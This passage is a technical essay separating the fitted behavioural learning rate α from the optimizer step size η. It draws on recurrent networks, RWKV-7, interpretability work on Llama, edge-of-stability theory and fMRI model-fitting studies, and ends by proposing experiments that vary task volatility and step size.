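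In *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe RWKV-7, a family of language models with an "in-context learning rate". This is a vector of rates between 0 and 1, one for each channel of the key, which a small network inside each layer computes from the current token and the one before it. They compare these rates to the step size of stochastic gradient descent, but that gradient descent updates the layer's memory while the model reads. They trained the weights with AdamW, a variant of Adam, using initial step sizes between 0.0004 and 0.0008 that fell to 0.00001 by the end.

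RWKV-7's in-context learning rate sets how much of an old value the layer removes. How much of the new value it adds also depends on a trained parameter, the replacement rate booster. In an example that ignores memory decay, the key is one-hot, the stored value is 0.5, the new value is 1 and the rate is 0.2. With the booster at 1, the layer removes a fifth of the old value and adds a fifth of the new one, which gives 0.6, as in the Rescorla–Wagner model. With the booster at 0, it removes a fifth of the old value but adds all of the new one, which gives 1.4. The memory also decays by up to 45.5% per step, even when there is no error to correct. A constant that Peng and colleagues set to 1 by hand multiplies all the in-context rates. The model therefore contains rates of all three origins: chosen by hand, trained into the weights and computed as activations.

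Later work has kept the term but changed the designs. *SANE* (2026) still describes RWKV-7's vector as an in-context learning rate. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates erasing from writing, so a single number no longer describes the update. *Deep Delta Learning* applies the DeltaNet rule across layers instead of across steps. Its rate acts as a step size, but it scales changes within one pass through the network and does not necessarily describe learning across trials.

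*Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) combines two kinds of rate, a write strength λ and a gradient step size η, in the formula for its DeltaNet-like update. For an input of length 1, with λ = 0.5 and η = 0.01, the update erases half of what the layer had stored for that input, then takes a gradient step scaled by λη = 0.005.

### Naming the rate

The symbols in these papers don't show which rate is meant:

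| Work | Symbol | What it stands for | Who or what sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* | α | Optimizer step size | The experimenter |
| Finn and colleagues' MAML paper | α | Inner step size | The experimenter or the outer loop |
| Miconi and colleagues' 2018 paper | η | Plasticity rate | The outer loop |
| Irie and Gershman | ηₜ | Update rate of DeltaNet | The layer, at each step |
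| *Gated DeltaNet-2* | αₜ | Share of its memory that the older Gated DeltaNet keeps | The layer, at each step |
| Peng and colleagues | α | Replacement rate booster | The outer loop |

The words are no more reliable, since *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) uses "writing strength" for what Irie and Gershman call a learning rate.

A clear name identifies what the rate changes and where its value comes from. If the value comes from fitting a model to choices, the rate is a fitted learning rate, even when the agent is still training. If it comes from the training configuration and scales changes to the weights, it is an optimizer step size, or an inner step size in the inner loop, as in MAML. A trained constant that governs a trace is a plasticity rate. If getting the value requires running the network on an input, it is an update rate, and the name should include the layer, head and step. When a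 language model with RWKV-7 layers plays a bandit, "in-context learning rate" could mean either the α fitted to its choices or one of the many rates its layers compute at every token.

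## Where in a trained network could each be found?

Most recurrent networks have no layer that computes an explicit update rate, but a learning model fitted to their choices can still give an α of 0.3. Building a Rescorla–Wagner learner from a single unit is the easiest way to see where such a rate could come from.

### A learner made of one unit

Collecting the terms that contain the old value puts the Rescorla–Wagner rule in another form:

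v ← (1 − α)v + αr

This update describes a recurrent unit with activation v that, on each trial, multiplies its previous activation by a recurrent weight of 1 − α and adds the reward times an input weight of α. Jensen writes value updates in a similar form, with a −V term for the decay and separate terms for the reward and the value of the next state.

With α at 0.3, the recurrent weight is 0.7 and the input weight is 0.3. If the activation is 0.5 and the reward is 1, the new activation is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. The original rule gives the same result, 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, but the unit never calculates the prediction error as a separate step. A network can therefore follow the Rescorla–Wagner rule exactly without any activation that represents the error.

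The recurrent weight determines how quickly old rewards lose their influence. A reward's contribution to the activation falls to 70% of its original size after one trial and to 34% after three. It halves about every 1.9 trials (log 0.5 / log 0.7).

The input weight is a less reliable guide to α because it depends on the scale of the activation. Suppose a second network uses a unit h that is always ten times as large as v. Its update is:

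h ← 0.7h + 3r

In a unit like this, α is 1 minus the recurrent weight. If the input weight increases from 0.3 to 3 and the connection from the unit to the choice becomes a tenth as strong, the network makes the same choices as before, and the recurrent weight is still 0.7. Adding a constant to the activation would change the unit's bias but not its recurrent weight.

In a larger network, there may be no single weight to read. Take two units that each keep 0.5 of their own activation, receive 0.2 of the other's, and add 0.15 of the reward:

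h₁ ← 0.5h₁ + 0.2h₂ + 0.15r

h₂ ← 0.2h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0.15r

Adding the two lines gives the original rule for the sum of the activations, which becomes 0.7 times its old value plus 0.3 times the reward. If the network chooses according to this sum, its α is 0.3, but none of its weights is 0.7 or 0.3. The 0.7 is an eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix, the factor by which the matrix scales activity in a particular direction (here, equal activity in both units).

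In a two-armed bandit, only the chosen arm's value should change. If each arm has its own unit, a fixed recurrent weight of 0.7 would make the unchosen arm's value decay too, so the weight has to be 0.7 for the chosen arm's unit and 1 for the other.

Many recurrent networks can do this with gates, which are activations that multiply other activations. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common alternative to the LSTM, the update is:

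h ← zh + (1 − z)n

The update gate z lies between 0 and 1, and n is a candidate for the new activation. If n is 1 after a reward and 0 after a failure, the activation update is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with α = 1 − z. z must be 0.7 for the chosen arm's unit and close to 1 for the other arm's.

The gate alone may not give α, though, because n can also depend on the old activation. If z is 0.5 and n contains 0.4h, the unit keeps 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 of its activation, so its α is 0.3, even though 1 − z is 0.5. To find α, an investigator has to work out how the whole update depends on the previous activation. The LSTM units of Wang and colleagues have separate gates for how much to keep and how much new input to add, so the two amounts need not add up to 1 as they do in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

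### Constant rates and changing rates

In the one-unit learner, α describes how the unit gets from one activation to the next. This update map depends on the weights, which are frozen, so α stays the same while the activations change:

| Trial | Reward | Value before the reward | Prediction error | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.755 | −0.755 | 0.3 |
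| 4 | 1 | 0.529 | 0.471 | 0.3 |

No unit's activity can correlate with the last column, because the numbers in that column are all identical and a correlation with a constant is undefined. A unit whose activation was always 0.3 would not help either, since many things in a network are constant.

The activations still contain information about α, in how the value changes from one trial to the next. After a reward of 1 each time, the value went from 0.50 to 0.65 between trials 1 and 2, and from 0.65 to 0.755 between trials 2 and 3. The starting values differed by 0.15 and the resulting values by 0.105. The ratio of these differences is 0.7, which equals 1 − α. With noisy data, regressing each activation on the previous one and the reward would estimate this ratio as the coefficient on the previous activation.

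Another approach is to calculate the value and prediction error for several candidate rates and see which series best matches the activations. With α at 0.6, for example, the third prediction error would be −0.92 instead of −0.755. This estimates α much as a fit to choices does, but from activations.

A rate that adapts can also appear directly in the activations. Suppose the input to a GRU's update gate is 1.39 in a stable period and 0 in a volatile one. The gate's squashing function turns these inputs into z values of 0.8 and 0.5. If n again depends only on the reward, α rises from 0.2 to 0.5. An investigator could then decode α from the gate, or from any unit that carries information about volatility to it. The 37% of units that tracked volatility in Wang and colleagues' network are candidates for such units, although their activity may have other effects.

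However, a network can change the rate without having separate units for it. The rate can depend on the value, so that the same prediction error moves a high value less than a moderate one. Every unit that tracks the value would then also correlate with the rate.

### Update rules in very small networks

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, found such a dependence in a network small enough to examine completely. They trained GRU networks, often with only one to four units, to predict the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. In one task, two monkeys made 15,500 choices between two arms whose reward probabilities of 70% and 30% swapped without notice.

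For the animal tasks, Ji-An and colleagues compared the networks with more than 30 existing models, including Rescorla–Wagner and Bayesian models. The networks have many more parameters, so they judged all the models on trials they had not used for fitting. The networks predicted the animals' choices better than all of these models in every animal dataset. Two units were enough for the monkeys' task, and four for the most complex animal task. The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to overtake the simpler models, unless a larger network trained on all the animals guided their training.

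To study the update map, Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in the network's preference on each trial against its preference before the trial. They measured preference as the log odds of choosing arm A over arm B:

L = log(P(A)/P(B))

For a Rescorla–Wagner learner, this plot consists of straight lines. In the one-variable version, where B's value is always the negative of A's, a reward of 1 for choosing A changes the preference by:

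ΔL = α(2β − L)

With α at 0.3 and β at 2, the preference rises by 1.2 when L is 0, by 0.6 when L is 2, and not at all when L is 4. The slope of the line is −0.3, which is −α, so α can be read from the plot.

For one monkey, the lines of the one-unit network were curved, which Ji-An and colleagues interpret as a learning rate that depends on the current preference. The network's only unit represents that preference, so the rate changed without a separate unit to represent it. In other respects, the network resembled a Rescorla–Wagner learner more than a Bayesian one. For example, unrewarded choices moved it towards indifference between the arms.

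After an unrewarded choice, a two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices unexpectedly moved the chosen arm's value towards the other arm's value instead of towards zero. Suppose the chosen arm has a value of 0.8, the other arm has 0.3, and the rate is 0.3. The Rescorla–Wagner rule lowers the chosen arm's value to 0.56, whereas moving it towards the other arm's value lowers it to 0.65.

To test this finding, Ji-An and colleagues added the drift to a standard reinforcement-learning model. The new model predicted the monkey's choices better than models in which values drift to zero, and nearly as well as the two-unit network. After a rewarded choice, the new model multiplies the chosen arm's old value by a constant D and adds 1. The input weight is therefore 1 for any value of D, and the learning rate on those trials is 1 − D, as in the rescaled unit above.

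Whether the monkey's brain contains two such variables is a separate question, and Ji-An and colleagues leave predictions of neural activity to future work. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce behaviour, including characteristic errors, on another cognitive task. They report that the networks' dynamics matched qualitative features of recordings from macaques.

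Ji-An and colleagues fitted the tiny networks using Adam with a step size η of 0.005, which does not measure how fast a monkey learns.

Ji-An and colleagues applied the same method to an agent they had meta-trained to earn reward on a version of the two-step task. Wang and colleagues had concluded from their own agent's choices and prediction errors that it behaved like a model-based learner. Ji-An and colleagues point out that other strategies can produce the same patterns. Their agent's plotted changes in preference resembled those of a Bayesian learner that tracks which of the two places is currently better, and differed from those of the model-based learners they fitted to it.

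Such a Bayesian learner has no constant α. Suppose one of two places gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the learner assigns a probability of 0.5 to the first place being better. After a reward in the second place, this probability falls to 0.2. If it had started at 0.98, the same reward would have lowered it only to 0.92, because strong earlier evidence outweighs one surprising outcome. In a Rescorla–Wagner learner, by contrast, a more surprising reward always produces a larger change. If a researcher fitted a constant α to the Bayesian learner, that α would not have to correspond to any recurrent weight.

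The agent wasn't perfectly Bayesian either. Starting from the same preference, it could update that preference slightly differently depending on the earlier choices and rewards that had led to it. The result casts doubt on the model-based reading of Wang and colleagues' network but doesn't establish what that network does, because Ji-An and colleagues trained their own agent.

Repeating the analysis on an LSTM also presents a practical obstacle. A GRU's unit activations fully determine its next state for a given input, but an LSTM has internal cell states as well, so an investigator who records only its units' outputs will miss part of its memory.

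### Value and prediction error in a language model

A large language model has far too many activations for such plots. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, instead searched Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, for activations that follow values and prediction errors. They used the temporal-difference (TD) error, which extends the prediction error to tasks with several steps:

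δ = r + γ max Q(next) − Q(current)

Q is the estimated value of an action. The term max Q(next) is the value of the best action available after the current one, and γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0, the TD error is the Rescorla–Wagner prediction error.

The researchers first had Llama make two choices in a row, with a reward only after the second. Each of the 100 runs had 30 episodes, and the choices in the first seven were random. Llama did better than chance and often found the best route, while the smaller 8B version did not. A learner with TD errors predicted Llama's choices better than one that considered only immediate rewards. This is unsurprising because the first choice was never rewarded directly.

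Each of Llama's 80 blocks outputs 8,192 numbers for every token, and a single concept can be spread over many of them. Demircan and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder for each block, a small network that learns to rebuild the block's output from a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then looked for features whose activity correlated with the values and TD errors of the fitted learner.

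The feature that best matched the TD error was in block 34. Its activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the error, so it accounts for about a third of the error's variation. The researchers picked this feature from many candidates, which tends to inflate the correlation, so the feature's effect on behaviour is more important evidence than the correlation.

They tested that effect by setting the feature to zero before each choice. Llama then performed significantly worse, and the TD learner fitted its choices less well. Within the same block, removing the feature least correlated with the TD error did not worsen this fit. When they set the TD feature to −10, later blocks tracked values and TD errors less closely.

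They found similar effects in two other tasks:

| Task for Llama | Features removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the moves of simulated learners on a 5 × 5 grid | Four features from block 40 onwards, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error | Predictions became significantly worse, while removing the least correlated features had little effect |
| Predict the next item in a random walk over a network of 15 items, without rewards | The feature in block 64 that best matched the TD error | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

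In the random walk, each item had about four neighbours, so even a perfect predictor would be right only about a quarter of the time. After the feature was gone, later blocks soon tracked the TD error again, which suggests that Llama had more than one source for this information.

The interventions show that the features matter for these tasks, but not exactly what the features do. A feature that signals reward in general would also correlate with the TD error, and removing it would impair learning too. The control features may have had less effect partly because they were less active to begin with. Demircan and colleagues also note that their autoencoders are task-specific, that they studied only one model family, and that they did not identify the circuits that compute the errors.

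The study also doesn't locate α. Multiplying a series by a constant leaves its correlations unchanged, so a feature that represents δ and one that represents 0.3δ would correlate equally well with the TD error. The feature's magnitude could already include the factor of 0.3, or the weights applied to the feature could supply it.

An intervention could change α even if no feature represents α. If one feature supplied the whole prediction error to the value update, halving its activity would have the same effect as halving α, and setting it to zero would stop learning. In Llama, the feature is probably not the only source of the prediction error, so halving its activity might reduce the fitted rate by less than half.

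### Traces of the training settings

The optimizer step size η cannot be found in a frozen network, because the network's next activation depends only on the weights, the previous activations and the input. The training configuration records η, and a saved checkpoint that includes the optimizer's settings may also do so.

Training settings can nevertheless leave statistical traces in the weights. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained about 16,000 small image classifiers with randomly chosen settings, including the dataset, optimizer (Adam, RMSProp or gradient descent with momentum), activation function, batch size, and method for choosing the starting weights. They then trained further networks, called meta-classifiers, to infer the settings from the finished weights.

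Across 3,000 classifiers with the same architecture, a meta-classifier given all 92,868 weights predicted most settings fairly accurately, but not the batch size. A simple linear method given summary statistics for each layer, such as the mean and spread of the weights, did nearly as well on some settings. The most useful statistics for identifying the optimizer were those of the biases in the convolutional layers, which process small patches of the image. Meta-classifiers could also infer much from only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network, and the method used to set the starting weights was the easiest setting to recognise.

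Eilertsen and colleagues also varied the step size between 0.0002 and 0.005, but apparently did not train a meta-classifier to predict it. Their success in predicting the optimizer makes it plausible that η also leaves a trace, but the optimizer and η are different settings. It would also be unclear which η to predict, because they reduced the step size by 4% after every pass through the data, leaving it at 13% of its initial value after 50 passes.

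Later work found traces of the training data in trained networks. *MLDS* (2021) describes classifiers that identified which of five data sources a network had learned from. With 1,000 example networks per source, the best classifier was right 99% to 100% of the time. With 100 sources, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

These methods depend on large collections of similar networks with known settings, and no such collection exists for a single large agent with an unusual design. Even a successful prediction would reveal only how someone trained the network. The weights that help to identify Adam as the optimizer may not be the ones that determine how a reward changes the agent's next choice.

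### Loss curvature and the step size

For one kind of training, theory and experiment connect η to a measurable property of the trained network. Suppose the loss is ½ax², where a is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. The slope is ax, so one step of gradient descent gives:

x ← x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

If a is above 2/η, the factor 1 − ηa is below −1. Each step then overshoots the minimum and ends up further away on the other side. Widrow and Hoff's limit on the loop gain is the same condition, since their error curve a(x − b)² has curvature 2a.

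With many weights, the curvature differs between directions, and the largest curvature limits the step size η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a loss that has curvatures of 20 and 1. When η is 0.09, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum in the steep direction by −0.8 and the search converges, but when η is 0.11, the factor is −1.2 and the search diverges.

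Cohen and colleagues then trained neural networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data for every update, and measured the largest curvature, which they call the sharpness, during training. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from one step to the next but kept falling over longer periods. They found this in fully connected and convolutional networks and in a small transformer.

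Cohen and colleagues showed that η was limiting the sharpness by changing the step size during training. They trained a network with an η of 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off near 200. When they reduced η to 2/300, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped rising at the new limit of 300. The sharpness therefore reflects the most recent step size, which may differ from the initial one.

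The limit can greatly affect where training ends up. In a VGG image classifier, the sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228 when the researchers simulated training with infinitely small steps. The same network trained in 329 updates with an η of 0.16, for which 2/η is 12.5.

In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and explained why its final sharpness is close to 2/η, with a proof that covers a large region of starting points. Theorists are still working on the more general case, for example in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

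It is tempting to use the result in reverse and estimate η as 2 divided by the sharpness. This requires knowing the optimizer, because momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, changes the limit. Cohen and colleagues derive the limits for two common versions. For a sharpness of 200 and a momentum setting of 0.9, they imply quite different step sizes:

| Training method | Limit on the sharpness | η implied by a sharpness of 200 |
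|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 2/η | 0.010 |
| Polyak momentum | 3.8/η | 0.019 |
| Nesterov momentum | 1.36/η | 0.007 |

The estimate also requires the training loss and data, because the curvature depends on the loss as well as the weights. Like η, the curvature depends on the units chosen for the weights.

Engineers almost never train neural networks with full-batch gradient descent. When each update uses a small random sample of the data, the sharpness doesn't always settle, and Cohen and colleagues could not predict its level from the training settings. Larger steps and smaller samples tend to lower the sharpness. Even with full batches, the sharpness typically drops late in training if the loss is cross-entropy, which is common for classifiers, and it never reaches the limit if η is very small.

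For Wang and colleagues' volatile-bandit network, 2/η would be 40,000. There is no reason to expect a curvature of 40,000 in the network, because they trained it with RMSProp on freshly generated episodes.

### Why the curvature doesn't set α

The curvature describes how the loss would change if the weights changed, but the weights stay fixed during a frozen test. The fitted α describes how the activations respond to rewards given those fixed weights.

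A small example shows that the two can vary separately. Suppose the recurrent loop of the one-unit learner passes through two connections in a row, with weights a and b. The unit then keeps a fraction ab of its activation, so α is 1 − ab. Let the training loss be half the squared difference between ab and the best fraction for the task. At the minimum, the largest curvature is a² + b². The table compares three trained networks, two of them from a task where the best α is 0.3 and one from a task where it is 0.6:

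| Weights a and b | Fraction kept | α | Largest curvature | Largest η at which gradient descent is stable there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.837 and 0.837 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.43 |
| 7 and 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 49 | 0.04 |
| 1.13 and 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.43 |

With an η of 0.1, gradient descent could settle at the weights in the first row but not at those in the second, where it would overshoot, so the step size can influence which weights training finds. But the networks in these two rows respond identically to every reward if their input and output weights are the same, and a fit to their choices would then return an α of 0.3 for both. The networks in the first and third rows have the same curvature, but one has twice the α of the other.

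## How does confusing them misdirect a search, and what test would separate them?

An investigator who confuses α with η could make at least five mistakes when searching a trained network for its learning rate or trying to change that rate. These are inferences from how the two rates work, not descriptions of particular studies.

### Looking for η in the network

Suppose an investigator reads in the training configuration that η was 0.001, as in the 2016 experiment on a bandit with changing odds, and scans the network for a weight with that value. The scan will probably find a close match. In a network with 10,000 weights that follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, about eight weights lie within 10% of 0.001.

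These matches are coincidences, because the optimizer uses η to scale weight changes and doesn't store it in a weight. The investigator could check this by retraining the network with an η of 0.002. If a weight stored η, it would then be 0.002.

Some learners do have a weight that equals a learning rate, but that rate is α. Foucault and Meyniel (2021), in *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, compared their networks with Rescorla–Wagner learners whose only trainable parameter was α. They trained α by gradient descent with a step size η of 0.003, and the trained learner contains α but not η.

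No unit's activity can correlate with the optimizer's step size, η, within one frozen network, because η doesn't vary there. An investigator might therefore compare saved copies from different stages of training, because η often shrinks as training proceeds. But anything else that changes steadily during training, such as the size of the weights or the reward earned, will then correlate with η too. Repeating the training with a constant η would show whether a trend in the unit's activity depends on η.

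### Comparing agents trained with different step sizes

A researcher comparing slow and fast learners might train ten networks with an η of 0.0001 and ten with an η of 0.001, and treat the second group as agents with a high α. If both groups train on the same bandits until they stop improving, their fitted rates may be the same. The researcher would then find no difference in activations related to α, and might conclude that the activations contain no information about α, when in fact α didn't differ between the groups.

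If training stops early, the fitted rates may differ because the group with the larger η is further along. But the groups will then also differ in how much reward they earn and how consistently they choose, so a difference in their activations could reflect the fitted rate, the reward or the consistency.

Changing the agents' training tasks is a better way to produce different values of α. Foucault and Meyniel found that networks trained in more changeable environments updated their predictions more during testing. The researcher should still fit α to each agent, because training doesn't always reach the best rate for the task.

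The researcher might also use the same two groups of networks to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input, to tell which η a network was trained with. Being right on 95% of new trials would not show that the probe detects the agent's learning rate, because η can change a network in other ways, and the probe may rely on those changes without any information about how the network responds to rewards.

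The 95% may also be misleading if the new trials come from the same 20 networks. Unit 7 in one network has no particular relation to unit 7 in another, so the probe may have memorised each network's activations. Thousands of trials from 20 networks give only 20 independent examples of the effect of η. The researcher should test the probe on networks that were not used to train it.

Two further sets of networks would show what the probe detects. In the first set, every network has the same step size η, but some trained on stable tasks and others on volatile ones, so their fitted α differs. In the second set, the networks differ in η but have the same fitted α. A probe for α should separate the networks in the first set and perform at chance in the second, and a probe for η should do the opposite. A probe for α that passes this test might still be detecting how volatile the training tasks were,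 rather than α.

### Looking where the weights changed most

Large gradients during training only show where training was changing the network. Learning within an episode depends on the activations that carry information from one trial to the next, and these may be in a layer whose weights hardly changed. An investigator who confuses the two kinds of learning might find that the gradients were largest in one layer and wrongly conclude that the agent learns from rewards in that layer during an episode.

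Foucault and Meyniel trained networks in which this separation was complete. The networks predicted a sequence of zeros and ones in which the probability of a one jumped to a new value at random moments, on average once every 75 observations. In some networks, training changed only the weights and bias of the output unit, and the recurrent weights kept their random starting values. The output unit used only the current activations, so all memory of earlier observations was in the recurrent layer, which training had not changed.

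These networks still reached about 88% of the optimal score, compared with 99% for fully trained networks of the same size, on a scale where 0% is chance. They also updated somewhat faster after a jump in the probability, but the speedup was much smaller than in the fully trained networks. A map of the gradients would have shown only the output unit.

The two sites can also be the same. Hattori and colleagues found that mice relied on plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex while acquiring their skill and on activity in the same region when using it. A search for synaptic change would have found the right region but would not have shown that the trained mice relied on its activity. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* suggests that in people, fast learning occurs in neural activity and slow learning in synaptic weights, but the study could not determine where either took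 place.

An investigator can test a layer of the network directly by freezing the weights and running two episodes, one in which the left arm gives rewards and one in which the right arm does. Partway through, the investigator copies the layer's memory state from the first episode into the second. If the agent then prefers the left arm in the second episode, that layer carries what the agent learned from the rewards.

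### Fine-tuning for faster adaptation

An engineer whose agent adapts too slowly within episodes might fine-tune it with a larger η. If the agent has already reached the best α for its training tasks, more training on those tasks should not improve α, whatever the step size. Performance may stay the same, or it may fall because larger steps make the weights fluctuate more.

The earlier example of a network with one weight w, which serves as its learning rate, shows the difference between changing η and changing the tasks. Suppose the network has settled at 0.10, the best rate for its slowly drifting rewards. The engineer then fine-tunes it either on the same tasks or on faster-drifting ones, for which the best rate is 0.62:

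| Fine-tuning tasks | η | α after 100 updates | α after 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Same tasks | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Faster drift | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Faster drift | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

The new tasks determine α's final value, and η determines how soon α reaches it. An engineer who changed the tasks and raised η at the same time, then stopped after 100 updates, might credit η with the whole improvement.

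A larger η can also appear to work if the original training stopped too early, but it only speeds up a change that a smaller η would also have produced with more training. This does not apply to an agent that keeps updating its weights while it acts.

### Why finding value units does not establish α

Suppose an investigator avoids all these mistakes. They fit an α of 0.3 to the agent's choices, use it to calculate the value and prediction error on each trial, and find units whose activity tracks them. This doesn't necessarily support an α of 0.3, because a different α might have led to the same units.

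Researchers often use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity, to look for brain regions whose signal follows the latent variables of a fitted model. In *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, Wilson and Niv (2015) asked how much the results change if the model has the wrong learning rate.

They considered a Rescorla–Wagner learner that receives one reward per trial from a distribution that never changes. Over many trials, the prediction errors calculated with two different rates, α₁ and α₂, have this correlation:

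(α₁ + α₂)√((2 − α₁)(2 − α₂)) / (2(α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂))

For the values, the correlation is:

√(α₁α₂(2 − α₁)(2 − α₂)) / (α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂)

If the true α is 0.3, the formulas give these results:

| α used in the analysis | Correlation with the true values | Correlation with the true prediction errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

In this setting, prediction errors computed with any wrong rate have a correlation of at least about 0.71 with the true ones. If an investigator used η (0.00005) by mistake, the estimated value would barely move over a few hundred trials, so each "prediction error" would be the reward minus a constant. These values would still have a correlation of 0.92 with the true prediction errors for an α of 0.3. The search would therefore find the prediction-error units, and its success would seem to confirm the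 wrong rate.

Wilson and Niv draw a related conclusion about brain signals. When the reward distribution is fixed, prediction errors always correlate strongly with rewards, so a simple regression may not show which of the two a brain region's activity reflects.

They then reanalysed two fMRI datasets, each with 16 participants, using 100 learning rates from 0.01 to 1. In the first experiment, a risky option paid 40 cents or nothing with equal probability. They examined the nucleus accumbens, a region whose signal often follows prediction errors. For most participants, the log-likelihood of the signal differed by less than 2 between the best and worst learning rates, which is too little to choose between them.

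The second experiment had four options whose payoffs drifted, and the analysis used the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where the signal was much stronger. The learning rate made more difference here, and Wilson and Niv could estimate an average rate of 0.36 (standard error 0.08) from the brain signal alone. But the choice of rate also changed what the region appeared to do. Its signal correlated significantly with prediction errors at low rates and with value at higher rates.

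These results don't mean that activations can never reveal α. Wilson and Niv show that the analysis becomes more sensitive with more trials or a stronger signal. A network has an advantage over a brain in both respects, because a researcher can record its activations without a scanner's noise for as many trials as needed. They give this formula for the t statistic, which measures how clearly a signal stands out:

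t = ρ·c·√(T − 2) / √(1 + c²(1 − ρ²))

Here ρ is the correlation between the assumed and true latent variables, c is the strength of the signal relative to the noise, and T is the number of trials. Suppose the true α is 0.3, the investigator uses 0.6, and T is 50. If the signal is as strong as the noise, the wrong rate lowers the t-statistic for the prediction errors only from 6.9 to 6.5. If the signal is ten times as strong, t falls from 69 to 24. The result is highly significant in every case, so significance doesn't identify α. With the stronger signal, however, the investigator could compare the fits for several rates and find that 0.3 clearly fits best.

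A wrong rate does more harm when researchers compare groups. In *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, Katahira and Toyama (2021) simulated 20 patients with an α of 0.2 and 20 healthy people with an α of 0.4, giving both groups equally strong brain responses to prediction errors. They then analysed everyone with a common α of 0.3, as some studies of depression had done, and the patients' responses appeared significantly weaker (p = 0.039).

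The false difference arises because values fluctuate more when α is higher. A common rate overstates these fluctuations in one group and understates them in the other, and this changes the regression's estimate of how strong the response is. When Katahira and Toyama entered the reward and the expected value into the regression separately, the false difference in the response to expected value was nearly three times as large, measured in standard deviations. The same problem could occur with networks trained on stable and volatile tasks. Using each agent's own α would help, but Katahira and Toyama also found false differences with individually fitted rates when the model left out a process that differed between the groups, such as forgetting.

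### The crossed experiment

To find out what α depends on, a researcher could vary η and the volatility of the training tasks independently. For example, the step sizes could be 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001, and the chance of the arms swapping on any given trial could be 1%, 5% or 20%. With ten random seeds for each of the nine combinations, this requires training 90 networks. The architecture, optimizer, batch size and every other setting would stay the same.

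The networks should reach similar performance before the researcher compares them, so that differences in α don't merely reflect how far training has got. The researcher could train each network until it earns, say, 98% of what an ideal learner earns on the same tasks. Raw reward is not a suitable measure because even an ideal learner earns less when the arms swap often.

Matching has two drawbacks. Some networks may never reach the threshold, and if most of those have a large η, the large-η networks that remain may be unusual. The threshold may also force α into a narrow range. If only values of α between 0.25 and 0.35 earn 98% of the optimum, all matched networks that learn in the Rescorla–Wagner way will have an α near 0.3, and η will seem to have no effect on α. The researcher should simulate Rescorla–Wagner learners to see how wide the range is, and report α for all networks after the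 same number of updates.

After training, the researcher freezes the weights and fits α and β to each network's choices. Every network should take the same test, at an intermediate volatility, because a network's fitted α can change with the task. A second test at each network's own training volatility would show how it learns in familiar conditions. The researcher should also check that the fit recovers known rates from simulated learners on both tests, including learners with β as high as the networks'.

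The table shows invented results for the extreme conditions under three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Stable tasks, small η | Stable tasks, large η | Volatile tasks, small η | Volatile tasks, large η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α follows the task | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| α follows η | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| The two interact | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

In the last row, η matters only when the tasks are volatile. The networks with a small η may not have finished learning to update quickly, in which case further training should close the gap. Task and step size could also both matter without interacting, in which case a larger η would raise α by the same amount at every volatility.

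If α does not seem to depend on η, the researcher should report how large an effect could have gone undetected. An estimated difference in α of 0.00 ± 0.02 between the smallest and largest step sizes would be good evidence against a substantial effect, but an estimate of 0.00 ± 0.30 would be weak evidence.

Published experiments cover parts of this design, but none of those described here crossed η with volatility. In the volatile bandit, Wang and colleagues changed the volatility but trained all eight networks with the same η. Foucault and Meyniel compared networks trained in more and less changeable environments, but they did not vary η independently. They chose η by automatic search for each type and size of network, such as 0.066 for an 11-unit network with gates and 0.017 for one without. Rabinowitz tried two step sizes but changed the optimizer at the same time.

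### Changing the activations and refitting

The crossed experiment would show what α depends on, but not which part of the network sets it. To find that out, a researcher has to change a candidate part and see whether α changes.

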